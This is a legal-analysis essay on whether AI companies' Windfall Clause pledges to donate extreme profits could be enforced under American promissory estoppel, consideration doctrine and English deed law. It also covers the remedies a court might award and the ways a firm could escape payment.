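# Promissory estoppel and the enforceability of AI firms' Windfall Clause pledges

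## The Windfall Clause and the law on promises to give

The Windfall Clause is a proposed agreement in which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) promises, well in advance, to donate part of its profits if they ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the proposal. Its six authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenAI was among their funders.

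A company that made a Windfall Clause pledge would get no payment or service in return for its money, and American courts do not ordinarily enforce a promise to make a gift. *The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* argues that the pledge would still be binding under promissory estoppel, a doctrine by which courts enforce some promises that other people have foreseeably acted on. If that argument is wrong and nothing else makes the pledge binding, a company that made enormous profits could keep all of them and suffer little beyond bad publicity.

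### Who promises what, and when

A firm that agrees to the Clause, called a signatory, promises donations to a distributor, a body that would spend them or pass them on for the common good. The contract is between the signatory and the distributor, so the intended beneficiaries, potentially everyone alive, are not parties to it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the form of the distributor open, but they ask that it spend the money effectively, answer to someone for its decisions, give the public some voice, and be acceptable enough for firms to sign.

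The proposal envisions a scenario in which AI systems can do most of the work that people now do for wages, and the income flows to the shareholders of a handful of companies. The authors consider this unlikely but possible. They say they would welcome a government tax on such profits instead, but they argue that a private promise requires only the consent of individual firms, not a political majority, and that the money could cross borders more easily than tax revenue does.

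*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper that came before the full report, describes the promise as an *ex ante* commitment, meaning that it should take effect before any individual firm has a serious prospect of a windfall. The promise then costs a firm little in expectation, because the firm is giving up part of a sum it will probably never earn. The full report adds a political reason to commit early. People will negotiate over the gains from AI more sensibly while nobody has them yet than when some parties have become vastly richer and others resent it.

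O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company might sign to earn goodwill among customers, ease its dealings with regulators and foreign governments, and gain an advantage in hiring. On hiring, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. The company would enjoy these benefits for years before it paid anything, but only if outsiders believed that it would eventually pay. By 2020, AI companies had published plenty of ethical principles, many of which critics had dismissed as "ethics washing".

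By the time the windfall arrives, the firm already has the goodwill and recruits that its promise attracted, and it may owe hundreds of billions of dollars. The managers who made the promise may have left. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start unless a court would enforce it. Firms therefore have a reason to sign the Clause only if it is credible, which requires it to be legally binding.

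### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues offer a formula that works like an income tax. It compares a firm's annual profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profit, with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The table shows the rates and a worked example from O'Keefe and colleagues, in which a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060 in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

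| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice | Slice in the 2060 example | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | first $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | next $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | remaining $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, which is 0.1% of $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion (1% of $268 trillion), which comes to $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion of its $5 trillion profit, it owes 20%, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the firm's profit.

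Because the rates are marginal, the donation owed never jumps. A firm whose profit rises just above 1% of world output pays 20 cents on each further dollar and keeps the rest, so it has no reason to hold its profit below that threshold. *The Windfall Clause* presents the brackets as an illustration and mentions several alternatives. One would tie the donation to the firm's stock market value, which managers can't easily depress without angering shareholders. But a firm could then owe a donation in a year when it made no profit.

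In 2020 nearly every company in the world was in the zero bracket. *The Windfall Clause* identified one exception, the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, had earned about 0.06% of gross world product. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and one of the largest AI developers, has since crossed the 0.1% line. It reported income before income taxes of $158.826 billion for 2025, its latest full year. World output that year was $118.176 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026). The 0.1% line was therefore about $118.2 billion, and Alphabet's profit exceeded it by $40.65 billion. Had Alphabet signed a Clause with these brackets, it would have owed 1% of the excess, or $406.5 million.

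So the lowest bracket that requires any payment would already apply. On the same two sets of figures, Alphabet would also have owed about $82 million for 2024, but nothing for 2023. These sums are ordinary for corporate philanthropy. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $446.7 million that year, according to the figure that O'Keefe and colleagues cite. Alphabet's 2025 profit would have had to be more than seven times as large to reach the 20% rate.

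The result depends on how one measures world output. The IMF also publishes a figure at purchasing power parities, which corrects for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. By that measure, the world produced $210.3 trillion in 2025, so the threshold would have been $210.3 billion and Alphabet would have owed nothing. A real contract would have to specify the measure.

Profit is also hard to define. About $24.6 billion of Alphabet's 2025 income came from gains on securities, though its operating income alone, at $129 billion, would still have passed the threshold at market exchange rates. *谷歌 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 2008.55 亿美元，同比增长 105.55%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Alphabet's net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was $200.855 billion. The IMF forecast reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) has world output for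 the whole year at a little over $128 trillion, which puts the threshold near $128 billion. Alphabet had passed that by September, even after tax. But $99.03 billion of its income in the second quarter came from stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, and in the third quarter such holdings lost $8.66 billion, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). A signatory could therefore owe a donation because shares it had not sold rose in price.

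None of this is a windfall as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, which is profit that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Alphabet still gets most of its revenue from advertising. The brackets are based only on the size of the profit, whatever its source. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments to start early, partly so that both sides could practice while the stakes were low. They also wanted this because a firm that has been paying for years will find it harder to tell a court that it never meant to be bound.

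### Why courts do not ordinarily enforce a promise to give

American contract law normally enforces a promise only if there is consideration, which is whatever the other party gives or promises in exchange for it. An intention to be bound is not enough. If a shopkeeper tells a food bank that she will give it $20,000 next spring, and the food bank offers nothing in return, there is no consideration and she may ordinarily change her mind. If she had instead agreed to pay $20,000 for the food bank's old delivery van, she would be bound even if the van were worth half that, because courts seldom consider whether an exchange was a good one.

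Once the shopkeeper has handed over the money, she can't demand it back. Courts hesitate only when the gift is still a promise, and the legal scholar Lon Fuller gave the classic explanation in a 1941 essay. An exchange leaves evidence that somebody made a promise, and having to bargain makes people stop and think. Without a bargain, a generous promise is easy to make on impulse and easy for a disappointed relative to invent. Courts also have some reason to treat these promises differently because a person who doesn't receive a gift is usually no worse off than before.

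Fuller's reasons apply rather weakly to a Windfall Clause. A company's lawyers would draft it, its board would vote on it, and nobody would later doubt that it existed. The rule still applies, because courts look for an exchange and do not accept careful deliberation as a substitute. In earlier centuries a donor could make a written promise binding by putting a wax seal on it, but in most American states a seal no longer has that effect. The signatory's hope for goodwill does not help much either. The shopkeeper may hope that her gift will bring in customers, but that hope is her motive for giving, not something the food bank provides in exchange.

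### Section 90

Promissory estoppel is the main way around the requirement of consideration, and it developed in large part from cases about charities. American churches and colleges used to raise money through signed pledges, and they often hired builders before the money came in. When a donor backed out, or a dead donor's executors refused to pay, judges who wanted to enforce the pledge had to find consideration for it. Some found it in the other donors' pledges, and others in an implied promise by the college to carry on its work. Neither theory was very convincing. In 1932 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published its first Restatement of Contracts, a summary of the common law that courts take very seriously but that binds them only where they adopt it. Section 90 set out a general rule for promises that people had relied on, drawn from the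 charity cases and from cases about promises of land and promises within families. The second Restatement revised the rule in 1981.

The current text is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*. Under subsection (1), a promise binds without consideration when four things are true:

1. Someone made a promise. A prediction, or a statement of what one hopes to do, falls short. "I'd love to help with your new cold room" commits the shopkeeper to nothing.
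2. The person who made it should reasonably have expected it to lead the recipient, or some third person, to act or to hold back from acting. The test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the shopkeeper can't escape by saying that it never crossed her mind. If the director told her that the food bank would order a cold room as soon as it had her word, she should have expected the order.
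3. The promise did have that effect. The food bank ordered the cold room and paid a deposit because of what she had said. If it had signed the order a week before she spoke, this condition would fail.
4. "Injustice can be avoided only by enforcement" of the promise. This one leaves the most to the judge. If the supplier will refund the deposit in full, the food bank may have lost nothing that calls for a remedy.

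A further sentence allows the court to limit the remedy as justice requires. The food bank might therefore prove every element and recover only its deposit, not the $20,000. The 1932 version had no such sentence. It was also stricter about reliance, because the recipient's action had to be "definite and substantial" and the text did not mention reliance by third persons.

Subsection (2) makes an exception for marriage settlements and charitable subscriptions. A charitable subscription is a promise to donate to a charity, and the charity need not prove that the promise led anyone to do anything. Suppose the shopkeeper backs out before the food bank has acted on the promise. The food bank's claim would fail under subsection (1) for lack of reliance, but it could still succeed under subsection (2). The other requirements still apply. There must be a promise that a reasonable person would expect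 others to act on, and a court must find that justice requires enforcement.

The exception could matter a great deal for a Windfall Clause, because a distributor that has waited decades for a windfall may have little evidence of reliance, perhaps only a small office and some plans. If the distributor is a charity, it would not have to prove reliance under subsection (2), but only in a state whose courts have adopted the subsection, and several have declined to.

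## Whether the pledge would bind the firm

O'Keefe and colleagues make their case that the Clause is enforceable in little more than a page of an appendix. They first argue that the agreement could provide consideration by requiring the distributor to do things for the signatory, such as publicising its generosity and setting up philanthropic programmes. The Clause would then be an ordinary contract, even though publicity is worth far less than the donation.

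If the distributor promises nothing, they turn to section 90. They argue that the promise binds because a signatory should expect the distributor or some third party to act on it. They cite comment f of the section's official commentary, under which an ordinary promise of a gift binds only after a definite and substantial change of position, but for charitable pledges "a probability of reliance is enough". They also cite illustration 17, in which a donor orally promises a university $100,000 in five annual instalments for a fund-raising campaign already under way. The donor's agent confirms the promise in writing, and the donor dies after two payments. The promise binds the estate, even though the university's only reliance was to continue its campaign.

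Courts in California and New York still require evidence that somebody acted on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think the Clause would satisfy these courts too, because people would have set up distributors to receive the money or induced other firms to sign. They conclude that the Clause "would be binding", but in the main text of the same report they write only that it "could be binding", which is closer to the case law.

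### What the distributor gives in return

The argument from consideration is the sounder half, because American judges have accepted very slight duties in return as consideration. The best-known example is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had pledged the college $5,000, payable after her death, for a fund in her name. She paid $1,000 early but later withdrew the pledge, and after she died the college sued her estate for the rest. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the college, by accepting the $1,000, had implicitly promised to maintain the memorial, and that this promise was consideration for the whole pledge. He also wrote favorably about promissory estoppel but did not rest the decision on it.

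A signatory's small early payments could have the same effect. If a distributor accepted the first payment on terms that obliged it to publicise the gift every year, a court that followed *Allegheny* could find a bargain covering the later, much larger ones.

A charity's return promise is not consideration if it only commits the charity to something it must already do, such as spending its money on charitable purposes. Some courts have overlooked this rule in order to enforce pledges, and the law professor Drennan (2015) criticises them for it in *Charitable Pledges*. Of the two duties that O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest, setting up philanthropic programmes is therefore doubtful consideration, since a distributor exists to do that anyway. A promise to publicise the donor is safer, because nothing obliges a charity to advertise its donors.

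The exchange must also be genuine. Drennan gives the example of a father who wants to bind himself to give his son $1,000, so he takes a book worth $1 in return. There is no contract, because neither of them regards the promise as given in exchange for the book. A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would argue that a few press releases were like the $1 book. The distributor could reply that firms sign the Clause largely to earn goodwill, so they actually want the publicity. Drennan thinks that many large modern pledges are ordinary contracts for a similar reason: the donor is buying the right to put a name on a building.

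### Which states excuse a charity from proving reliance

If the distributor has promised nothing of value, its claim depends on section 90 and on which state's law applies. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found only two states whose courts had accepted subsection (2), or its result, without qualification. The table gives the positions of these two states and six others.

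| State | What a charity must show if it gave no consideration | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | A promise; no reliance | *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell* (1974) |
| New Jersey | A promise; no reliance | *Jewish Federation v. Barondess* (1989), a trial court |
| Massachusetts | Reliance | *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989) |
| Maryland | Reliance, of a definite and substantial kind | *Maryland National Bank v. United Jewish Appeal* (1979) |
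| Florida | Actual reliance of a substantial kind | *Mount Sinai Hospital v. Jordan* (1974) |
| Delaware | Reliance that would make withdrawal seriously harmful | *Danby v. Osteopathic Hospital Association* (1954) |
| New York | Reliance, usually a liability that the charity took on | *I. & I. Holding v. Gainsburg* (1938) |
| California | Action on the faith of the promise | *Los Angeles Traction v. Wilshire* (1902) |

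Even a count of two states may be too high, because the New Jersey judge relied on public policy without expressly adopting subsection (2), and Drennan counts only Iowa. On the other side, Maryland's highest court had a special reason for declining to change its rule in 1988. The federal tax authority, the party with a real interest in opposing the change, was not in the case.

*Salsbury* is the closest precedent for a Windfall Clause, because the donor was a corporation. Northwestern Bell, a telephone company, promised in a letter to give a new college in Charles City, Iowa, $15,000 over three years. The college later failed, and the company did not pay. The Iowa Supreme Court enforced the promise. The court drew on a draft of the second Restatement and thought it "more logical" to hold donors to charitable pledges without any showing of consideration or reliance.

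In *DeLeo*, by contrast, the Massachusetts court refused to enforce the pledge. During his last illness, a man told his rabbi several times, in front of witnesses, that he would give the congregation $25,000. The congregation budgeted the money to convert a storage room into a library named after him, but he died without paying. The court held that the budget entry did not show reliance, because it only recorded the congregation's hope of receiving the money. Unlike the memorial in *Allegheny*, the plan to name the library after him was not consideration, because there was no evidence that it had induced him to promise.

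A Windfall Clause would be in writing, like the promise in *Salsbury*, and the signatory would still exist to defend itself. The court's concern in the congregation's case about enforcing oral promises against the dead would therefore not arise. But a distributor's plans for spending a future windfall are much like the congregation's budget, which the court found insufficient to show reliance.

### Delaware

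Many large American companies, including AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law therefore governs their directors' duties, but a contract can name another state's law to govern it. Delaware law still matters here because a firm may well prefer the law its lawyers know.

In *Danby*, the president of a hospital charity had agreed to guarantee its bank loan for up to $40,000, and the Delaware Supreme Court held him to it under promissory estoppel. The court also stated a general rule that a donor may revoke a bare promise to a charity until the charity has relied on it and put itself in "a legal position from which it cannot be expected to extricate itself" without substantial injury. Drennan notes that, in the same opinion, the court called some of the theories other courts had used to enforce pledges "legal heresy".

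*Danby* came 27 years before the second Restatement, and Delaware is not among the states that Abely lists as having accepted subsection (2). A careful lawyer would therefore assume that a Delaware court would ask what the distributor had committed itself to. Loans, leases and grant contracts would fit the *Danby* test well, but merely registering a name and appointing a board of trustees would not.

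### The condition that subsection (2) leaves in place

Even in Iowa, a distributor would have to meet section 90's condition that only enforcement can avoid injustice. O'Keefe and colleagues quote that condition but do not apply it. They argue that a signatory should foresee reliance, and from that they conclude that the Clause binds.

A company's pledge has already failed on this ground. The Arizona grocery chain Bashas' promised a hospital foundation $250,000 in ten annual payments, paid $40,000 and went bankrupt. In 2012 a federal court accepted that subsection (2) does not require reliance, but it found no injustice in leaving the rest unpaid. Abely reports that the foundation's survival was not at stake, that it had signed no contracts in reliance on the pledge, and that there was no evidence that other donors had given because of it. The foundation thus lost because it had not relied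 on the pledge, even though subsection (2) was supposed to make reliance unnecessary. The bankruptcy probably also hurt the foundation's case, since paying it would have left less for other creditors, an argument that a firm with windfall profits could not make.

The official comments list what a court should weigh when it considers injustice, and for a Windfall Clause the factors conflict. The formality of the promise favours the distributor, because a board would have approved a long written agreement. Abely cites the contracts scholar Charles Knapp, who suggested that courts should give such factors more weight when a charity cannot show reliance. Courts also weigh how substantial the reliance was "in relation to the remedy sought". A distributor that had spent $2 million and was asking for $400 billion would do very badly on that measure, although the comments add that reliance on a charitable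 pledge need not be substantial. A third factor is whether the promisor would be unjustly enriched. This may be the distributor's best argument on injustice, because the signatory would have enjoyed years of goodwill and easier hiring from a promise it then broke. The argument is untested, because those benefits would have come from customers and employees, not from the distributor.

### What reliance a distributor could show

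In most states, the distributor therefore needs evidence that somebody acted on the promise. The cases that O'Keefe and colleagues cite from California and New York involved real expense. In *Wilshire*, a streetcar company had paid about $1,500 for a franchise. In a 1901 New York case, people had founded a college at the donor's request. When a New York donor died before his church had acted on his promise, the church lost. Even illustration 17 comes from a case with more reliance than its wording suggests. According to Abely, the drafters based it on a 1958 case in which a hospital had committed itself to a pavilion costing about $7.5 million and had built a fifth of it by the time the donor died.

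Some judges have accepted much less as reliance. An Illinois court in the 1930s inferred reliance from a charity's continued operation, since the charity might have saved its money and cut back if it had known the donor would default. That reasoning helps a hospital or an orphanage, but it does little for a distributor that has no money to save and no programmes to cut.

The design of the Clause makes reliance even harder to show. The pledge's expected cost to firms is low because the windfall will probably never come, and for the same reason no sensible distributor would borrow against it or hire staff to spend it. The less likely the payment, the less a distributor can reasonably do in reliance on it. Abely quotes the scholar Mary Becker on a related circularity, that charities rely on pledges as legally enforceable only if courts enforce them. A distributor whose lawyers warned that the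 promise might not be binding would hold back and so have less reliance to show.

The distributor's estoppel claim would be stronger once a firm began to pay. The roughly $406 million that Alphabet would have owed for 2025 could support clinics or scholarships with long commitments. If a signatory paid on that scale for several years and then stopped, the distributor might have leases, staff and grant contracts that it could not meet, and a court could see the harm. The early payments that O'Keefe and his co-authors value as evidence of intent would then also have induced reliance. The distributor would lack this protection if a firm jumped to a windfall within a year or two and repudiated the Clause before the distributor had built anything.

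Recruiting other signatories is a weaker answer than the appendix implies. New York's highest court said in *I. & I. Holding*, which the appendix cites for New York's rule, that a request for others to contribute "is not consideration". Maryland's highest court treated a donor's pledge that had helped to bring in others as a fund-raising technique, and a Delaware court rejected the theory of mutual pledges in 1938. California's Supreme Court, however, accepted in 1874 that subscribers can bind one another when they share an aim that none could achieve alone. Reliance is separate from consideration, and section 90 covers reliance by third persons. If a second AI firm could prove that it signed because the first had, that would give some support for enforcing the first firm's pledge. But the second firm would have to be willing to testify, and it might prefer that neither pledge be enforced.

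### What courts do in practice

Charitable pledges look harder to enforce under the doctrine than they have been in court. Drennan cites a count of more than 300 American cases since 1817. Courts have generally enforced the pledge in these cases, often on theories that he considers fictions. He also collected 57 forms that charities use for pledges lasting several years and found that about 95% did not make clear whether the pledge was binding, including about 85% that gave no hint.

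Drennan objects that this misleads donors, most of whom would assume they could stop giving if a charity wasted money or their own circumstances changed. Because courts enforce the pledge regardless of the wording on the form, charities have no reason to be candid, and their directors may even have a duty to sue people who thought they were making a gift. He thinks courts should enforce a pledge only if it met the ordinary rules of contract or promissory estoppel, or if there was clear and convincing evidence that the donor meant to be legally bound.

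Drennan's criticism does not apply to a well-drafted Windfall Clause. A corporation that signed an agreement containing the word "binding", on legal advice, could not claim to be surprised that it was bound. Its pledge would meet his stricter test more easily than the pledges that courts enforce against donors under the present test.

Past enforcement of charitable pledges is still an uncertain guide to how courts would treat a Windfall Clause. Most of the cases involved modest sums, and judges have openly stretched the rules because they thought private charity deserved help. Kentucky's highest court resisted in 1943, partly because giving a charity the rights of a creditor could let it take a large share of a shrunken estate even if it had lost nothing because of the promise. A judge who would stretch a rule for a $5,000 scholarship fund might hesitate when the pledge was worth a noticeable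 fraction of the world economy and the firm could appeal every point.

### The English alternative

Estoppel helps a distributor less under English law, but it is also easier to do without. In *England & Wales & Windfalls* (2022), a study of the Clause under English law, John Bridge explains that promissory estoppel there is "a shield, not a sword", so a defendant can rely on it but a distributor could not sue on it. English courts also generally do not enforce charitable pledges, and the Supreme Court of Canada followed them in 1934 when it refused a college's claim to $5,000.

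According to Bridge, this hardly matters because the parties can sign the Clause as a deed, a formal document that English courts enforce without consideration, much as American courts once enforced promises under seal. The parties can also supply consideration, and English judges accept almost anything as consideration. In 1959 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that three used chocolate wrappers were enough. Bridge recommends doing both, partly because a deed alone would limit the orders a court could make against the firm.

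A token payment of $1 from the distributor might count as consideration in an English court, as the chocolate wrappers did. An American court might still treat it as a pretense, like the father's purchase of the $1 book, so an American drafter can't simply rely on the English approach.

### Drafting that does not depend on estoppel

The remedy is to give the signatory something it would otherwise pay for, and Bridge suggests that the distributor could help with the firm's other charitable grants. This would be better consideration than publicity. Consultants charge for such work, so a court would find it hard to call the exchange a sham. Helping with grants also avoids a risk that Bridge sees in British competition law, where regulators might treat loud promotion of the Clause across the industry as coordination between rivals. He thinks this is unlikely, but it would make the agreement void.

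The work should start when the firm signs, so that the distributor has performed its side for years before any windfall arrives. The contract should say that the distributor does the work in exchange for the firm's promise, including its promise of the largest payments, which would answer the objection that defeated the library in *DeLeo*. It should also say that the firm intends to be legally bound. A Louisiana court once refused to enforce a pledge to Dillard University because it considered the pledge a publicity gimmick, and a signatory with no better defence might try the same argument. In Pennsylvania, such a statement also prevents a signed promise from failing for lack of consideration, under the state's Uniform Written Obligations Act. This makes Pennsylvania law the nearest American equivalent of an English deed.

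If a court rejected all of this, the distributor could still invoke Section 90. To prepare, it should keep a dated record of every lease, hire and grant it commits to because of the Clause, and send the firm a copy each year so the firm could not later say it had no reason to expect them.

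## What a court would award and what could block payment

A distributor that proved every element of section 90 might still recover very little, because the section lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". Suppose a distributor has spent $5 million on offices, staff and plans when a firm refuses to pay the $488 billion it owes in the 2060 example. Expectation damages would give the distributor what the firm promised, which is the full $488 billion. If the court awarded reliance damages instead, the firm would repay only the $5 million the distributor lost by relying on the promise and would keep 99.999% of the money.

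### Full payment or expenses only

O'Keefe and colleagues address this risk in an endnote. They accept that a court may sometimes measure relief by reliance, but they think courts do so mainly to avoid unjustly enriching the person who received the promise, a concern they consider irrelevant here. They add that courts often enforce such promises in full, and they cite two California cases.

Their reading of the official commentary is doubtful. Comment d, which Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints, supports the distributor by describing full enforcement as "often appropriate". But under the same comment, the factors that decide whether a court grants any relief also decide how much, so a distributor's small expenses could count against it on both questions. The only unjust enrichment the comment mentions is that of the person who made the promise.

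In one of the comment's illustrations, a radio wholesaler mistakenly tells a shopkeeper that the manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer. The shopkeeper spends $1,150 getting ready and recovers that sum, but not the profit he would have made on his first 30 radios. In a second version, the wholesaler deliberately misleads him, with the manufacturer's approval, and makes him buy a dead dealer's stock, and the shopkeeper recovers the lost profit too. A firm that gained goodwill for years while planning never to pay might therefore face a larger award than one that changed its mind.

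In the first California case, *Los Angeles Traction Co. v. Wilshire* (Gray, 1902), the court enforced a promise of $2,000 to a streetcar company. The defendants owned property that the line would make more valuable, and they had promised to pay thirty days after the company finished its tracks to a particular street corner. The company built the line, and Gray held that it had fully performed its side of the deal. It had therefore done much more than buy its $1,505 franchise, which the endnote treats as the full extent of its reliance. In the second case, from 1899, a committee had spent $593.38 more than it had collected from subscribers, so the unpaid pledges went towards that shortfall.

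Neither case shows a court awarding a sum far out of proportion to the claimant's reliance. Even on the endnote's figures, the promise in *Wilshire* was worth about 1.3 times the reliance, while the promise in the 2060 example would be worth nearly 100,000 times the reliance.

The distributor has a better argument in comment f, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote for another purpose. According to the comment, courts that enforce a charitable pledge because of reliance make no effort "to consider whether partial enforcement would be appropriate". A distributor that qualified as a charity could argue that a court should enforce the pledge in full or not at all. But the comment describes how judges have treated pledges of ordinary size, and it does not oblige them to treat a $488 billion pledge the same way.

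Past awards also favour the distributor. *The Many Faces of Promissory Estoppel*, a study of more than 300 cases decided between 1981 and 2008, found that courts generally award expectation damages, much as they would for an ordinary breach of contract. Surprisingly few judges required the claimant to show separately that justice called for enforcement. On this record, a distributor with several years of grants and leases behind it would have a fair chance of full payment, but one with $5 million of expenses would be seeking an extreme award under a rule that expressly lets the judge reduce it. That rule does not apply to an ordinary contract supported by consideration, so drafting the pledge as one would protect the amount as well as make the pledge more likely to bind.

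### Suing before the money arrives

Bridge, who was a law student when he wrote, thinks an English court would offer only weak remedies even if the promise were binding. He is mainly concerned with a firm that breaks the agreement before a windfall, or soon after one begins, perhaps by selling the technology that would have produced it. He accepts that a distributor suing for an overdue payment would be in a much better position.

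After an early breach, the distributor would be claiming the value of a lost chance. English courts value such a chance unless they regard it as "remote speculation", in which case they award nothing. The distributor would have to persuade a judge that one company was about to earn more than 1% of world output, while that company's lawyers denied it. Bridge expects such a claim to sound outlandish until it comes true. Much of the evidence would be in the firm's internal messages and technical records, and the people making the decision could deliberately write little down.

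An order of specific performance would make the firm do what it had promised, so the court would not need a valuation. English courts refuse such an order for a donative promise, even one in a deed. They may also refuse it because damages are normally enough when the promise is to pay money. Nor will they force a firm to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. American law is less strict about donative promises. In one of the section 90 illustrations, a court orders a man to keep his free promise not to build in front of his neighbour's view. But that illustration concerns land, and a distributor owed cash would still have to explain why damages were inadequate.

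Bridge concludes that a firm would usually gain by breaching, because a firm that refuses to pay has to do so only if it loses in court. On the 2060 figures, a firm with a 99% chance of losing would still save $4.88 billion on average by refusing, before legal fees. Bridge acknowledges that this comparison leaves out the goodwill and staff the firm would lose. It also leaves out any interest the court added. These consequences deter most debtors, but they would deter a firm less if it no longer needed to borrow and its AI systems did most of its work.

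Bridge proposes several changes to the contract. It could send disputes about the value of future payments to a panel of experts, whose decisions English courts rarely set aside. But the firm would press for experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly, and it would know more about its own prospects than they did. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, which might stop the firm from arguing otherwise in court. Bridge thinks judges would probably strike out this term as a penalty, because the firm could owe billions for breaking a promise that most likely would never have required it to pay anything. A term that made specific performance the main remedy probably wouldn't bind a judge either, though it might discourage a firm from challenging it.

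His most useful suggestion is that the firm promise shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that the distributor could not buy on the market, because they treat such shares as unique. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which a nonprofit holds bonds that it can convert into shares only once the firm earns windfall profits. The distributor would then already own the bonds when a dispute began. The firm might have to amend its corporate charter to create the shares, which is harder than signing a contract.

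### Ways around the Clause

A firm could avoid paying without breaching the Clause by booking its profits in a parent, subsidiary or sister company that had not signed. If only a subsidiary signed, for example, the parent could move the profitable work elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the parent sign and would calculate the donation on the whole group's worldwide profit. Accounting rules help, because a parent's income statement should already include the companies in which it owns a majority. The contract would need a further term to cover companies in which the group owned slightly less than half.

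The firm could also pay its profits out as dividends before the distributor collected anything. Dividends do not reduce profit, so the firm would owe as much as before, but it might have no money left to pay. Delaware generally allows a company to pay dividends only out of its surplus, and a donation that the company is legally bound to make reduces that surplus. Under a narrow exception, a company with no surplus can pay dividends from the net profits of the current or previous year. O’Keefe and colleagues would therefore require a signatory to pay the distributor first. They concede that their answer fails if the Clause is not legally binding when the payment falls due.

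The most serious risk is a sale of the AI assets to a company that has not signed the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a sale would be bad business. If the assets were worth $3 trillion, of which the Clause would eventually take $2 trillion, shareholders would lose by accepting anything below $3 trillion, because the sale price counts as profit and the Clause would take its share of that too. Directors who sold for less would breach their duties.

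This works only if the price reflects the coming windfall. Suppose a firm with no other profits sold its AI division for a gain of $1 trillion in a world economy the size of 2025's. The gain would still be below the 1% threshold, so the firm would owe about $8.8 billion. If the division later earned trillions of dollars a year, the buyer would owe nothing. Bridge describes a version that would suit shareholders even better. A well-informed shareholder pushes the firm to exchange the division for shares in the buyer, and the firm passes those shares on to its own shareholders. They still own part of the technology but are free of the Clause.

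To undo the deal, the distributor would have to prove the division's value on the day of the transfer and show that both the firm and the buyer acted in bad faith. If the Clause were well known, the buyer would find it harder to claim that it bought in good faith. The contract could instead forbid the firm to sell important AI assets unless the buyer also signed the Clause. But the firm would want some freedom to license and sell its products, and the parties would have to specify the important systems before anyone knew which ones would matter.

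In a 2020 critique, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that no drafting could be relied on to withstand a firm's incentive to escape the Clause. He suggested that a firm that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid paying. His figures are invented, and the $10 trillion is too high under the illustrative brackets. In the 2025 world economy, those brackets would require a firm with $11 trillion in profit to donate about $2 trillion, so escaping would be worth at most that much for the year. That is still vastly more than the drafters could spend, since they must write the Clause long before the windfall, perhaps on a budget of $10 million.

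Leike compared this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000 for their defence. Even there, McDonald's outspent the campaigners by less than a thousand to one, and they lost. His argument is weaker if legal spending has diminishing returns, because another billion dollars may not change a judge's mind once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined every document.

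A firm's wealth could have more influence outside the courtroom. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm this powerful might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest that the firm promise to pay the distributor's legal fees and to share any AI system that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. The distributor would need this help most if the firm had stopped keeping its promises, so the distributor should collect money for legal fees in advance.

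### Could shareholders stop a willing board?

Even a board that wanted to pay could face a lawsuit from shareholders. American shareholders have no right to vote on corporate gifts (Ofer 2025, *Granting Favors*), so they would have to argue that the directors had breached their duties. This is difficult in Delaware because, under the business judgment rule, courts defer to informed and disinterested directors who act in good faith. Courts there also accept goodwill as a sufficient reason for a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's donation.

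Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable, and their guide is the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disputed whether a museum donation amounted to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court approved the donation without deciding which figure was right.

The 2060 donation is about 9.8% of the firm's profit, so it would fall just inside the guideline. Under the same brackets, the donation passes 10% of profit once the firm earns about 1.9% of world output and reaches 18% when the firm earns 10%, so a true windfall could produce gifts well above the guideline.

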